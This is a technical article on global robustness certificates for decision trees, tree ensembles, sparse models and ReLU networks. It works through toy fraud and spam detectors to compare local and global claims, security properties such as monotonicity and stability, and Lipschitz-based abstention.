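# Global robustness certificates for decision trees, sparse models and neural networks

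## Classifiers, input changes and certificates

A classifier is a function that takes a description of something, such as an email, a program file or a card payment, and returns one class from a fixed list. Someone who gains from a wrong answer can often alter the description. For example, spammers reword messages, and malware writers pad their files with harmless content. A robustness certificate is a proof that alterations of a stated kind do not change the class. Most published certificates are local, which means each covers a single input and the stated alterations to it. A global certificate covers every input, or every pair of inputs, that the classifier could receive.

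A classifier computes a score and uses it to pick a class. The score is one real number when there are two classes and one number per class when there are more. The predicted class changes where the score crosses some cut-off, and the margin of an input is the distance between its score and that cut-off. How the score changes with the input depends on the type of model, and this largely determines which proofs are feasible.

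### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts inputs by a sequence of threshold tests, each on one feature. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) uses a toy fraud detector with two features, transaction amount and sending device, and starts from a 200-dollar payment from an Android phone. An invented tree for this detector could classify all payments below 150 dollars as legitimate, Android payments of 150 dollars or more as fraud, and iPhone payments as fraud only at 1,000 dollars or more.

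This tree has four leaves, and the inputs that reach a given leaf form a leaf box, a product of one interval (or one set of categories) per feature. The box of the legitimate iPhone leaf is "150 up to 1,000 dollars" times "iPhone". *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes such boxes from the root down. The root's box is the whole input space, and each test splits one interval in two and leaves the others unchanged. A stump is a tree with a single test, so it has two boxes.

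Most practical models combine many trees. A random forest, as Breiman (2001) introduced it in *Random Forests*, grows each tree using random choices and then has the trees vote for a class. Forests in the widely used software library scikit-learn instead average the trees' class probabilities, according to its *Ensemble methods* page. The two versions can disagree on the same input, so a proof about one may not hold for the other. Boosting adds trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe the best-known boosting program, which scales down the values of each new tree and predicts with the sum of the values of the leaves that an input reaches. Of the 29 winning solutions published in 2015 by Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, 17 used XGBoost. Tree ensembles still dominate tasks with many categorical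 features, as *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) points out, although most research on robustness deals with deep networks and images.

For two classes, forests and boosted trees both add up the leaf values and classify by the sign of the total. For example, suppose one stump contributes +0.8 for amounts of 150 dollars or more and −0.5 below that, while another contributes +0.3 for Android and −0.6 for iPhone. A positive total means fraud. The stumps divide the inputs into four threshold cells, sets of inputs that give the same answer to every test, with totals of 1.1, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.1. The score is constant within each cell and jumps at the boundaries between cells.

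Ki and Guntuboyina (2026), in *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?*, put this in a formula. Each path from root to leaf corresponds to a product of indicators, functions equal to 1 where a condition holds and 0 elsewhere:

$$\prod_{j\in L}\mathbf{1}(x_j\ge l_j)\cdot\prod_{j\in U}\mathbf{1}(x_j<u_j)$$

Here $L$ and $U$ are the sets of features on which the path imposes a lower and an upper limit, respectively. An XGBoost score is a finite weighted sum of such products plus a constant, so it is a step function. The number of factors in a product cannot exceed the depth of the tree. XGBoost's maximum depth is 6 by default, so a leaf box then has at most six sides, however many features the data contain.

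If a classifier uses step functions, an input can have a large margin and still be close to the decision boundary. With the two stumps above, an Android payment of exactly 150 dollars has a score of 1.1, well on the fraud side, but a payment of 149.99 dollars has a score of −0.2.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU network computes its score in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds constants. Every layer except the last then replaces negative results with zero by applying the "rectified linear unit", $\max(z,0)$. The score is a continuous piecewise linear function of the input, which means that the input space divides into regions, the score is a linear function plus a constant on each region, and these functions agree where regions meet. Conversely, a ReLU network can compute any continuous piecewise linear function. *Mathematical theory of deep learning*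 (2024) gives a construction, and the result already appears in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016).

A limit on the slope of a classifier's score helps a proof, because the margin divided by the maximum slope gives a distance within which the class cannot change. Continuity alone helps less, since a continuous score can still be very steep. ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function, including one whose score climbs from −0.2 to 1.1 between 149.99 and 150 dollars. A tree has no finite slope limit at a threshold, because its score jumps there. Chen, Zhang and colleagues give this discontinuity as the reason why verification methods for networks do not carry over directly to trees.

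Trees do, however, leave only a finite list of cases to check. With 10 features and 20 different thresholds on each, an ensemble has at most $21^{10}$ threshold cells, about 17 trillion. Checking them one by one is impractical, but a method that discards most of them in bulk can reach an exact answer.

### Sparse models

A "sparse" model may use few of the available features, have few nonzero weights, or have few active units for any given input. In a linear classifier, the number of features used equals the number of nonzero weights, because a zero weight removes its feature. For example, a spam detector might be given a hundred features of a Twitter account but compute its score as 0.6 times the number of links per tweet, minus 0.002 times the number of followers, minus 0.5, so that only two features affect the score. In a deep network the two numbers can differ, since an engineer can delete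 90% of the weights and still leave every input feature connected to the output. A ReLU network in which most units output zero on each input may activate different units for different inputs, and so use nearly all its units across all inputs.

A short rule list is also sparse. The fraud tree above is equivalent to this list: payments of 1,000 dollars or more are fraud; otherwise, Android payments of 150 dollars or more are fraud; everything else is legitimate. A rule list applies only the first rule that fits, whereas a logic ensemble adds up the values of all the rules that fit. The list has the same jumps as the tree, but the linear spam detector's score is continuous. Sparsity and discontinuity are therefore separate properties, and a certificate may depend on either.

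### Four ways to measure a change

A certificate has to specify how much an attacker may change the input, usually measured by one of four distances. L0 counts the features that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature. Categorical features must first be encoded as numbers, commonly by giving each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 elsewhere, so Android becomes (1, 0) and iPhone (0, 1). If we count the device as one feature for L0, three possible changes from 200 dollars and Android have the following distances.

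| New input | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 dollars, Android | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 dollars, iPhone | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2,000 dollars, iPhone | 2 | 1,802 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Under L-infinity distance, adding one dollar to the amount is as large a change as switching phones. If the analyst records amounts in thousands of dollars instead, switching phones becomes a thousand times larger a change than adding a dollar, even though nothing about the fraudster has changed.

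Each distance suits a different kind of attacker. A limit on L0 fits someone who can change only a few features but can set them to any value. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, argue that this is often the realistic case in security, where some features cost almost nothing to replace. L1 fits an attacker who can make a limited total change, either to one feature or spread over many. L2 also limits the total, but it can stay small when an attacker makes many small changes, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes for pixels, and it is hard to match to anything a fraudster does. L-infinity lets the attacker change every feature at once, each by no more than a fixed amount, which describes faint noise over a whole image fairly well. It also suits trees, because the inputs within a given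 L-infinity distance form a box, and any overlap between that box and a leaf's box is also a box.

Kireev and colleagues object to all four distances for tabular data. There is no good way to decide whether a change from Android to iPhone is imperceptible, and a fraudster doesn't need it to be. They argue that attackers are limited by cost, which can be measured in money, can differ between raising a feature and lowering it, and can add up over features. A defender need not know the costs exactly, because protection against an attacker with low costs also protects against one with higher costs. Their argument is persuasive for fraud but less so for sensor noise, which involves no such costs. Most certificates in the literature still use one of the four distances.

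### Proofs at one input

Write $F(x)$ for the class of input $x$. A local certificate at $x$, for a distance $p$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, is a proof of the statement

$$\varphi(x):\quad \text{for all } x',\ \text{if } \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon \text{ then } F(x')=F(x).$$

The proof is easy for a single tree. In the fraud tree, an attacker who can change only the amount of the 200-dollar Android payment can reach only one legitimate box. That box begins just below 150 dollars, so any change of up to 50 dollars leaves the payment in the fraud class. Chen, Zhang and colleagues do the same for a tree of any size under L-infinity. For every leaf with a different class, they compute how far each feature would have to move to enter the leaf's box and keep the largest of those moves. They then take the smallest result over all such leaves. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes.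 For an ensemble, the exact problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which a verifier also proves $\varphi(x)$. Each proof is a local certificate for one input. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, Chen, Zhang and colleagues certified 78% of the test set for a boosted ensemble of 200 trees at an L-infinity radius of 0.2. Verification took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact solver.

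An attack that finds an altered input with a different class gives an upper bound on the same quantity, since the smallest harmful change is at most that large. A failed attack gives no bound. For example, someone could try a million higher amounts for the 200-dollar Android payment without changing the class, even though lowering the amount by 51 dollars would change it. Accuracy under attack therefore tends to overstate robustness, while certified accuracy understates it, as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) observes.

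How much certified accuracy understates true robust accuracy depends on the verifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a proof method as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. When a sound but incomplete verifier returns "not verified", the input may be vulnerable or the method may be too coarse. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification for networks, reports that complete methods do not scale to networks of common size, and that faster methods often give bounds too loose to be useful. For trees, however, exact checks are generally feasible despite the computation they require, according to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025).

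Rounding can make a verifier unsound. Complete verifiers for networks typically reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*). Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a benchmark built around such rounding errors on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. Trees have fewer places where rounding can occur, because comparing two stored numbers is exact and only the sum of leaf values is rounded.

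### Inputs outside the test set

The certificate at 200 dollars establishes the class of a 151-dollar Android payment, because the two amounts are within 50 dollars of each other. It does not establish that the 151-dollar payment is itself robust, and in fact reducing that payment by two dollars changes its class to legitimate. So even a perfect score on test inputs does not prove that any unchecked input is robust. At best it supports a statistical estimate, assuming that future inputs come from the same source as the test set. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) acknowledges that designers want to know about all "relevant" inputs but use the test set instead because no formal description of those inputs exists.

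The estimate can be unreliable even when the source stays the same. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, then tried to certify each on the same 100 test images. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points across the networks, but the certified share at an L-infinity radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. They also split the 100 images in half and compared the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation stayed above 0.96 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on images of frost on Mars. Sampling error may explain some of the weaker correlation. For a share measured on 50 images, it can reach about seven points, which is roughly the spread between the Mars networks.

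For security classifiers, Chen, Liao and colleagues move away from local certificates because malware changes over time and an attacker may pick starting points that are unlike anything in the test set and at which $\varphi(x)$ fails. Even if a spam filter has high certified accuracy on last year's messages, its certificates may not cover this year's.

### One input or all of them

The remedy is to change the quantifier. Let the domain be $X=X_1\times\dots\times X_n$, with one set of permitted values per feature, as in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025). A local certificate proves $\varphi(x)$ for one fixed $x$. A global certificate proves a statement of one of the forms

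$$\forall x\in X:\ \varphi(x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \forall x,x'\in X:\ \varphi(x,x').$$

The local statement already covers infinitely many altered inputs $x'$ when a feature is continuous. The global statement also lets the starting point vary, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs that may lie anywhere in the domain, even far from any data. The choice of domain therefore matters. If $X_1$ includes negative payments, a failure at minus 40 dollars refutes the claim. The formula no longer refers to the test set, and a shift in the distribution of inputs within $X$ cannot make a proven statement false.

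Chen, Liao and colleagues call global robustness "strictly stronger" than local robustness, which is true when both statements use the same $\varphi$ but does not hold across different properties. For example, a proof that a fraud score never falls as the amount rises covers every pair of payments that differ only in amount, but it does not give any payment a local certificate against a lower amount.

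## Which robustness claims can hold at every input

The most obvious global certificate puts "for all x" in front of the local statement φ(x). It would prove that no change of size ε ever alters the class, wherever the change starts:

$$\forall x,x'\in X:\quad \|x-x'\|_p\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ F(x)=F(x').$$

On a connected domain, only a classifier that gives every input the same class satisfies this claim. The short proof also shows how the claim must be weakened for other classifiers to satisfy it.

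### A walk between two classes

Suppose two inputs a and b receive different classes and the straight line between them stays inside the domain. We can divide the line into equal steps no longer than ε. Since a and b have different classes, at least one step joins two points with different classes. Those points are at most ε apart, which contradicts the claim that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same class.

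For example, the two-stump fraud detector has a threshold of 150 dollars for the amount. If ε is 30 dollars, a walk from a 200-dollar Android payment to a 100-dollar one can stop at 175, 150 and 125 dollars, and the class changes between 150 and 125.

The proof does not depend on the classifier's internal structure, so it covers trees and networks alike, and a smaller ε only adds steps. It does not require a straight line either. In any connected domain, a finite chain of steps no longer than ε links any two inputs. Otherwise, the inputs that such chains can reach from a and the inputs they cannot reach would split the domain into two separate pieces.

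Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result for real-valued features and add that at least one input is not robust at any ε, however small. Their example is a one-feature linear classifier that scikit-learn fitted to five training points without error. Its class changes at about 0.6946, and the nearest training point is 0.7. Someone who checked only the training points would find them all robust for any ε below 0.0054, but an input exactly at the threshold is not robust at any ε.

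A local certificate at 0.7 is a true statement about that input, despite the threshold at 0.6946. They therefore go too far in concluding that efforts to certify robustness are futile and that a classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be.

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves a harsher result for classifiers that must assign a class to every input. For nearly all examples of at least one class, moving the example a suitable distance in a random direction, in the space of features the classifier takes as input, changes its predicted class with probability close to one half. This is because at least one class fills no more than half the volume of a large enough ball. The distance may be enormous, so the theorem has little bearing on small changes, but it doesn't require the example to start near the boundary.

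### Features with separate values

Under L0, also known as Hamming distance, the walk from a to b replaces a's feature values with b's, one at a time. If a and b differ in k features, the walk visits k + 1 inputs, and the class must change at some step. So if every combination of permitted values is a permitted input, every non-constant classifier has an input whose class changes when a single feature changes. For example, on the walk from a 200-dollar Android payment to a 100-dollar iPhone payment, the class already changes when the amount drops.

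Izza and Marques-Silva make the same point about categorical features and discretized real-valued features. They also tested it on binarized neural networks, whose weights and units take only two values, and found counterexamples at a Hamming distance of one in every experiment.

The walk cannot cross a gap wider than ε between permitted values. If a bank records whole dollars and ε is 50 cents, the attacker cannot change any amount, so every classifier satisfies the claim trivially. If only some gaps are wider than ε, the claim still constrains the classifier. For example, if a shop sells gift cards for 25, 50 and 500 dollars and ε is 30 dollars, a classifier must give the 25-dollar and 50-dollar cards the same class but may give the 500-dollar card a different one.

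In general, a classifier satisfies the claim exactly when it gives the same output for any two inputs connected by a chain of steps of size ε or less. In a table that mixes feature types, such a classifier may be able to use some features but not others. Under L-infinity with ε = 0.5, for example, it can use the device, because switching from Android to iPhone is a step of size 1. It can't use the amount, which varies continuously, because steps of 0.5 or less connect any two values.

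### Ways to block the walk

A claim that a useful classifier can satisfy has to stop the walk somewhere. One option is abstention. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output ⊥, meaning that the classifier declines to give a class, and require

$$\forall x,x':\quad \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ F(x)=F(x')\ \text{ or }\ F(x)=\bot\ \text{ or }\ F(x')=\bot.$$

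Any path from one class to another must now cross a band of abstentions at least ε wide. If the fraud detector abstains from 140 up to 160 dollars, no payment it labels legitimate is within 20 dollars of one it labels fraud. This is the same as abstaining wherever a local certificate of radius 10 dollars is missing, and Leino and colleagues build networks on that principle.

An attacker can still lower a 165-dollar payment to 145 dollars and turn "fraud" into an abstention. No classifier that abstains on some inputs but not all can prevent this everywhere, because the walk applies to ⊥ as it does to any other output. The protection therefore depends on how the bank handles abstentions. Sending them to a human reviewer delays the fraudster and may expose the fraud, but if the bank lets them through, the attack succeeds.

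Another option is to limit which features the attacker can touch. For a set of features J, write $x\sim_J x'$ when the two inputs agree on every feature outside J. A classifier is insensitive to J if

$$\forall x\sim_J x':\quad F(x)=F(x').$$

A counterexample to insensitivity is called a sensitive pair. Insensitivity gives complete protection against an attacker who controls only J, however large the change. It is also very demanding, because the remaining features alone must determine the class. The fraud detector is insensitive to the device because, on either phone, it classifies payments of 150 dollars or more as fraud and smaller ones as legitimate. Its second stump changes the scores but never the class, so the bank could delete it without changing any decision.

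Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, object that this definition treats a flip between two hesitant answers like a flip between two confident ones. They convert the score s into a confidence with the logistic function $g(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at a score of zero. A classifier is (p, J)-sensitive if some pair $x\sim_J x'$ has

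$$g(s(x))\ge 0.5+p\quad\text{and}\quad g(s(x'))\le 0.5-p.$$

Two small trees that recommend television shows illustrate the difference. Changing one feature moves the score from −1.1 to 0.7, while changing another moves it from 10.1 to −9.9. Both pairs of scores count when p is 0, but only the second counts once p exceeds about 0.17.

The confidence gap suits fairness audits, one of the uses that Ahmad and colleagues mention. If changing only a person's gender turns a confident yes into a confident no, the model has a serious problem. The gap suits security less well, because an attacker doesn't need the classifier to be confident in the wrong answer. A fraudster whose score falls from 1.1 to −0.2 gets the money even though the classifier is nearly undecided.

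For security it makes more sense to put a condition on the starting input only. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, note that no non-trivial classifier meets the unconditional claim and replace it with one about confident inputs. Let A(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker can produce from x. For a class k and a threshold m, the claim is

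$$\forall x,\ \forall x'\in A(x):\quad F(x)=k\ \text{and}\ \text{margin}(x)\ge m\ \Rightarrow\ F(x')=k.$$

The margin is the lead of the winning class's score over the next highest, or the size of the score when there is only one. The goal is to find the smallest m that makes the claim true. The changes can include brightening an image or blackening a small square at its centre. A targeted version of the claim rules out only certain mistakes. For example, a designer might accept that a changed picture of a dog is classified as a cat but not as a truck.

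On a closed and bounded domain, a network's continuous score changes very little over a short enough distance. So for any m above zero, the network satisfies the claim at some ε, although that ε may be too small to be useful. Tree ensembles have no such guarantee. In the fraud detector, a payment with the highest score, 1.1, is one cent away from a payment classified as legitimate. The claim therefore holds for the fraud class only when m is above 1.1, and no payment scores that high.

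### Five properties for security classifiers

Chen, Liao and colleagues define five global properties for detectors of malware, spam and similar threats. All five concern the score s(x), where a score of zero or more means malicious.

**Monotonicity** in feature j requires the score never to fall as that feature rises:

$$\forall x\sim_{\{j\}}x':\quad x_j\le x'_j\ \Rightarrow\ s(x)\le s(x').$$

If an attacker can only add to a file, the score is monotone in every feature that additions raise, and additions affect nothing else, then a detected file stays detected whatever the attacker adds. This holds at every input, with no limit on the size of the additions and no condition on the model's confidence. The walk doesn't refute it, because going from "malicious" to "benign" would need a step that this attacker can't take, and it is acceptable for additions to make a harmless file look suspicious.

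Market prices can justify the direction of a monotonicity constraint. In an underground market for Twitter accounts, Chen, Liao and colleagues found that accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those listed as having longer names. They therefore required that the spam score never fall as the name gets longer. To lower the score by changing this feature, a spammer has to pay for a shorter name.

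**Stability** limits how far one feature can move the score when the attacker may replace its value freely:

$$\forall x\sim_{\{j\}}x':\quad |s(x)-s(x')|\le c.$$

When several features change, the limit is c times the number changed. A bound on score change protects every input whose score is at least c. Below that score, stability alone doesn't guarantee the class, because two close scores can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, which is Izza and Marques-Silva's objection to bounds of this kind. For Twitter spam accounts, Chen, Liao and colleagues set c to 8, and a score of 8 means a confidence of 99.97%. With a stricter limit of c = 2, the classifier caught 83.3% of spam accounts instead of 86.0%, and false alarms rose from 2.1% to 2.9%.

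**High confidence** brings the class back in. For a set J of low-cost features, which an attacker can change with little time, effort or money, it requires

$$\forall x\sim_J x':\quad g(s(x))\ge\delta\ \Rightarrow\ s(x')\ge 0.$$

Once the classifier is confident enough that an input is malicious, changes to the low-cost features, J, cannot make it pass as benign. These features may still decide doubtful cases. With δ at 0.98, the value in all the paper's experiments, the guarantee covers inputs with a score of at least 3.89. In the two Twitter tasks, the attacker may change any one low-cost feature but not several at once.

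It is enough to prove that changes to J never lower the score by more than $g^{-1}(\delta)$, the score that corresponds to confidence δ. An input that starts at or above that score then can't drop below zero. Since either member of a pair can be the starting point, a limit on decreases also limits increases, so this condition is the same as stability. This is why c = 2 is tight enough to guarantee the high-confidence property at δ = 0.98 in the Twitter task, while c = 8 is too loose.

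**Redundancy** makes the attacker work on several fronts. Sort the low-cost features into groups $J_1,\dots,J_M$ and let J be all of them together. The property is

$$\forall x\sim_J x':\quad g(s(x))\ge\delta\ \text{ and }\ x,x'\text{ agree on some whole group }J_m\ \Rightarrow\ s(x')\ge 0.$$

An attacker has to change at least one feature in every group to evade a confident detection. For Twitter accounts, the groups included the number of tweets and the share of tweets with links, and the requirement applied to any two of the four groups. A confidently detected spammer who only rewrote the links would stay detected.

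**Small neighbourhood** lets every feature change a little. With $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of feature i, it requires

$$\forall x,x':\quad \max_i\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\sigma_i}\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ |s(x)-s(x')|\le c\,\varepsilon.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the property independent of units, so dollars and thousands of dollars give the same answer. For a fixed ε, a tree ensemble can satisfy the property if its jumps are small enough. If the same c had to work for every ε, the permitted score change would shrink to zero with ε, which would rule out any jump along a continuous feature. The experiments also set generous limits. For Twitter accounts, they allowed a change of a tenth of a standard deviation to move the score by up to 5, enough to take an account from 98% confidence to well below the cut-off.

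### All the claims on one classifier

The fraud detector has four threshold cells, so anyone can check these properties by hand. Large payments score 1.1 from Android and 0.2 from iPhone, and small payments score −0.2 from Android and −1.1 from iPhone. These scores correspond to 75%, 55%, 45% and 25% confidence in fraud. We set δ to 0.7, so that only large Android payments count as confident detections, and treat the amount and the device as two groups for redundancy. For the small-neighbourhood property, we assume the amount has a standard deviation of 200 dollars and set ε to 0.1, which allows the amount to change by up to 20 dollars and does not allow the device to change.

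If small payments contribute −0.2 instead of −0.5, the scores of the four cells become 1.1, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.8.

| Claim | Small payments add −0.5 | Small payments add −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No 20-dollar change alters the class | False | False |
| Score never falls as the amount rises | True | True |
| Smallest stability limit for the amount | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Smallest stability limit for the device | 0.9 | 0.9 |
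| Class is insensitive to the device | True | False |
| Class is insensitive to the amount | False | False |
| Amount is sensitive with a gap of p = 0.1 | False | False |
| High confidence if the amount may change | False | True |
| High confidence if the device may change | True | True |
| High confidence if both may change | False | False |
| Redundancy of amount and device | False | True |
| Smallest c for the small neighbourhood | 13 | 10 |

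In the original detector, lowering the amount changes the score from 1.1, a confident detection of fraud, to −0.2, which classifies the payment as legitimate. This pair of inputs is enough to show that the detector satisfies neither high confidence for the amount nor redundancy. After the alteration, lowering the amount alone gives a score of 0.1 and switching to an iPhone alone gives 0.2, so the detector still classifies the payment as fraud in both cases. The payment gets through only if the fraudster makes both changes, which lowers the score to −0.8.

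The altered detector is no longer insensitive to the device, because it now classifies a small payment as fraud on Android but legitimate on iPhone. The change that better protects confident detections also makes it flag every Android payment, however small. None of the properties in the table penalizes this.

The device row for high confidence shows that the stability-based proof is sufficient but not necessary. The proof fails because changing the device can lower the score by 0.9, while a confidence of 0.7 corresponds to a score of only 0.85. The property still holds because every confident detection has a score of at least 1.1.

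### Claims that hold for the wrong reason

A classifier that always answers "legitimate" satisfies every property in the previous two sections except the unwanted sensitivity to the amount. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Beyond Robustness* about constant classifiers, whose answers no attack can change but which would be useless to a bank. A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the definition by Leino and colleagues, who rely on training for accuracy to rule it out.

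Any claim of robustness to changes in J is true if the classifier never uses J, and an unused feature is harder to spot. In experiments by Chen, Liao and colleagues on cryptojacking, the hidden use of visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, a boosted ensemble with monotonicity constraints also passed the high-confidence test, but only because none of its trees used the one low-cost feature. Dropping such features may do no harm on an easy task. On Twitter spam links, however, an ensemble restricted to high-cost features caught 79.9% of the spam, while a classifier with the high-confidence property that did use low-cost features caught 97.6%.

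A condition can also be so strict that no input meets it. The fraud detector never exceeds 75% confidence, so with δ at 0.98 it has the high-confidence property for any set of features, but the certificate protects no payments. The same can happen in published results. For cryptojacking, Chen, Liao and colleagues required stability with c = 0.1 for all seven features. Changing one feature then moves the score by at most 0.1, so any two scores differ by at most 0.7. A classifier that lets some page through must give that page a score below zero, so no page can score 0.7 or more, which is a confidence of about 67%. Their stable classifier also passed the high-confidence test at 98%, but by this arithmetic the test covered no inputs.

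A certificate is therefore hard to judge without also knowing the classifier's accuracy, how often it abstains, and what share of malicious inputs reach the confidence threshold.

### The objection that global claims ask too much

Calzavara and colleagues argue that stability over the whole input space is "often too strong", because it essentially requires the classifier to ignore the features that an attacker can change. They cite results from Chen, Liao and colleagues as evidence. On Twitter accounts, an ordinary XGBoost model and an ordinary neural network failed all five properties, and the only models in the study with verified stability had been trained to have a global property.

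The objection is right about insensitivity of the class, as the fraud detector's useless second stump shows, but it is less convincing against a limit on the score. Stability with c above zero lets a classifier use a low-cost feature as long as the feature doesn't dominate. A condition on confidence loosens the requirement further by leaving doubtful inputs unprotected. Such a classifier can gain a lot from features that an attacker controls. One detected 97.6% of spam links, although it raised false alarms on 5.4% of harmless links, compared with 1.5% for ordinary XGBoost. Ordinary models may fail to satisfy a property simply because they are easy to evade, so their failure is also a poor argument against it.

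Conditions on cost also weaken the demand, by applying it only to changes an attacker could afford. Chen, Liao and colleagues classify eight of the fifteen Twitter account features as low-cost, and they treat name length as low-cost only from five characters upward because shorter names are expensive. Calzavara and colleagues give each feature a price and the attacker a budget, so A(x) contains only the inputs whose total price fits the budget. The unconditional claim still fails if the attacker can afford even a small change in both directions to a continuous feature that affects the class, because the walk still works along that feature.

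Their deeper objection is that global properties ignore the distribution of the data. A proof that must hold everywhere can fail because of an input that no customer will ever send, and the designer may then give up accuracy to fix a harmless flaw. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that there is generally no formal description of the meaningful inputs, and that a claim about all inputs includes the meaningful ones. This reply works for proofs but not for refutations, because finding a sensitive pair of nonsensical inputs leaves open whether any realistic pair exists.

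Izza and Marques-Silva suggest stating explicit constraints that exclude impossible inputs, such as an elderly person with a young age. They prefer this to a probability distribution, which makes strange inputs unlikely but doesn't forbid them. Calzavara and colleagues' measure, resilience, requires that the prediction at a test input is correct, that no attack can change it, and that every input in a small neighbourhood of the test input lies in the stable region. This covers infinitely many unsampled inputs, but the claim is still regional and gives no guarantee far from the test set.

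Which claim is appropriate depends on who chooses the inputs. If they come from patients or sensors, a failure in a part of the domain where inputs rarely fall may never matter, so a regional claim is almost as useful as a global one. A spammer, however, can search for that part of the domain and send messages from it.

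## Slope bounds and abstention in continuous networks

An abstaining classifier has to decline to classify any input that lies too close to another class. Leino and colleagues compute a single limit on how fast the network's scores can change and compare each input's margin with that limit, which avoids a separate proof for each input.

### A limit on steepness

A score s has Lipschitz constant L, for a chosen distance, if

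$$|s(x)-s(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

The slope bound holds across the whole domain, so a single division gives a local certificate at any input. With two classes and a cut-off at zero, an input that scores 3 under a slope bound of 5 keeps its class within a distance of 3/5 = 0.6, even if nobody has tested that input.

With more classes, the designer has to control the lead of one class over another. The score of class i is $f_i(x)$, and $K_{ij}$ is a Lipschitz constant of the difference $f_j-f_i$. If the designer knows only one Lipschitz constant L for the whole list of scores, $\sqrt2\,L$ can be used as $K_{ij}$ under L2 distance, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026). The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same kind of certificate for other distances.

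*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) notes that computing the smallest valid constant of a network is NP-hard. Any larger constant is still sound, because it only shrinks the certificates. The usual upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. If one layer can stretch the gap between two inputs at most twofold and the next at most threefold, together they stretch it at most sixfold.

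Under L2 distance, the most that a weight matrix W can stretch a gap is its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. Added constants cancel when we subtract one output from another. ReLU never widens a gap, because max(u, 0) and max(v, 0) are at most as far apart as u and v. In the last layer, only the rows $w_i$ and $w_j$ of the two competing classes matter. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, combine these steps into a bound for a network of n layers:

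$$K_{ij}\le\|w_j-w_i\|_2\,\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}\|W_k\|.$$

### The abstention rule and its proof

Let j be the class with the highest score at x. The rule returns j if

$$f_j(x)-f_i(x)>K_{ij}\,\varepsilon\quad\text{for every other class }i,$$

and abstains otherwise. Leino and colleagues build this into the network as an extra output, $f_\bot(x)=\max_{i\ne j}\,(f_i(x)+K_{ij}\varepsilon)$. If this output is at least as high as the score of j, a rival might overtake j within a distance of ε, and the network abstains.

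Whenever the rule returns a class $j$, that answer has a local certificate. For every other class $i$, moving the input by at most $\varepsilon$ changes $f_j-f_i$ by at most $K_{ij}\varepsilon$, which is less than $j$'s lead over $i$, so $j$ still has the highest score.

The guarantee for pairs needs only half as wide a margin. Suppose the network applies the rule with ε/2 in place of ε, and returns class j at x and a different class i at x′. Then

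$$f_j(x)-f_i(x)>\tfrac12K_{ij}\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f_i(x')-f_j(x')>\tfrac12K_{ij}\varepsilon.$$

Adding the two inequalities shows that $f_j-f_i$ changes by more than $K_{ij}\varepsilon$ between x and x′. By the definition of $K_{ij}$, the two inputs are then more than ε apart. So no two inputs in the domain within ε of each other receive different classes. Leino and colleagues prove this through the midpoint of x and x′, which would need to have both classes. The proof above assumes only a limit on how much the score changes between x and x′, so it can be reused for trees.

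### A small network worked through

Take a fraud network with two continuous features, the amount a in hundreds of dollars and the age b of the account in years. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1=\max(2a-1,0),\qquad h_2=\max(b,0),$$

and it scores fraud as $1.5h_1$ and legitimate as $2h_2$. The first layer stretches a gap at most twofold. The two rows of the last layer are (1.5, 0) and (0, 2), and their difference has length 2.5. The bound is therefore K = 2 × 2.5 = 5.

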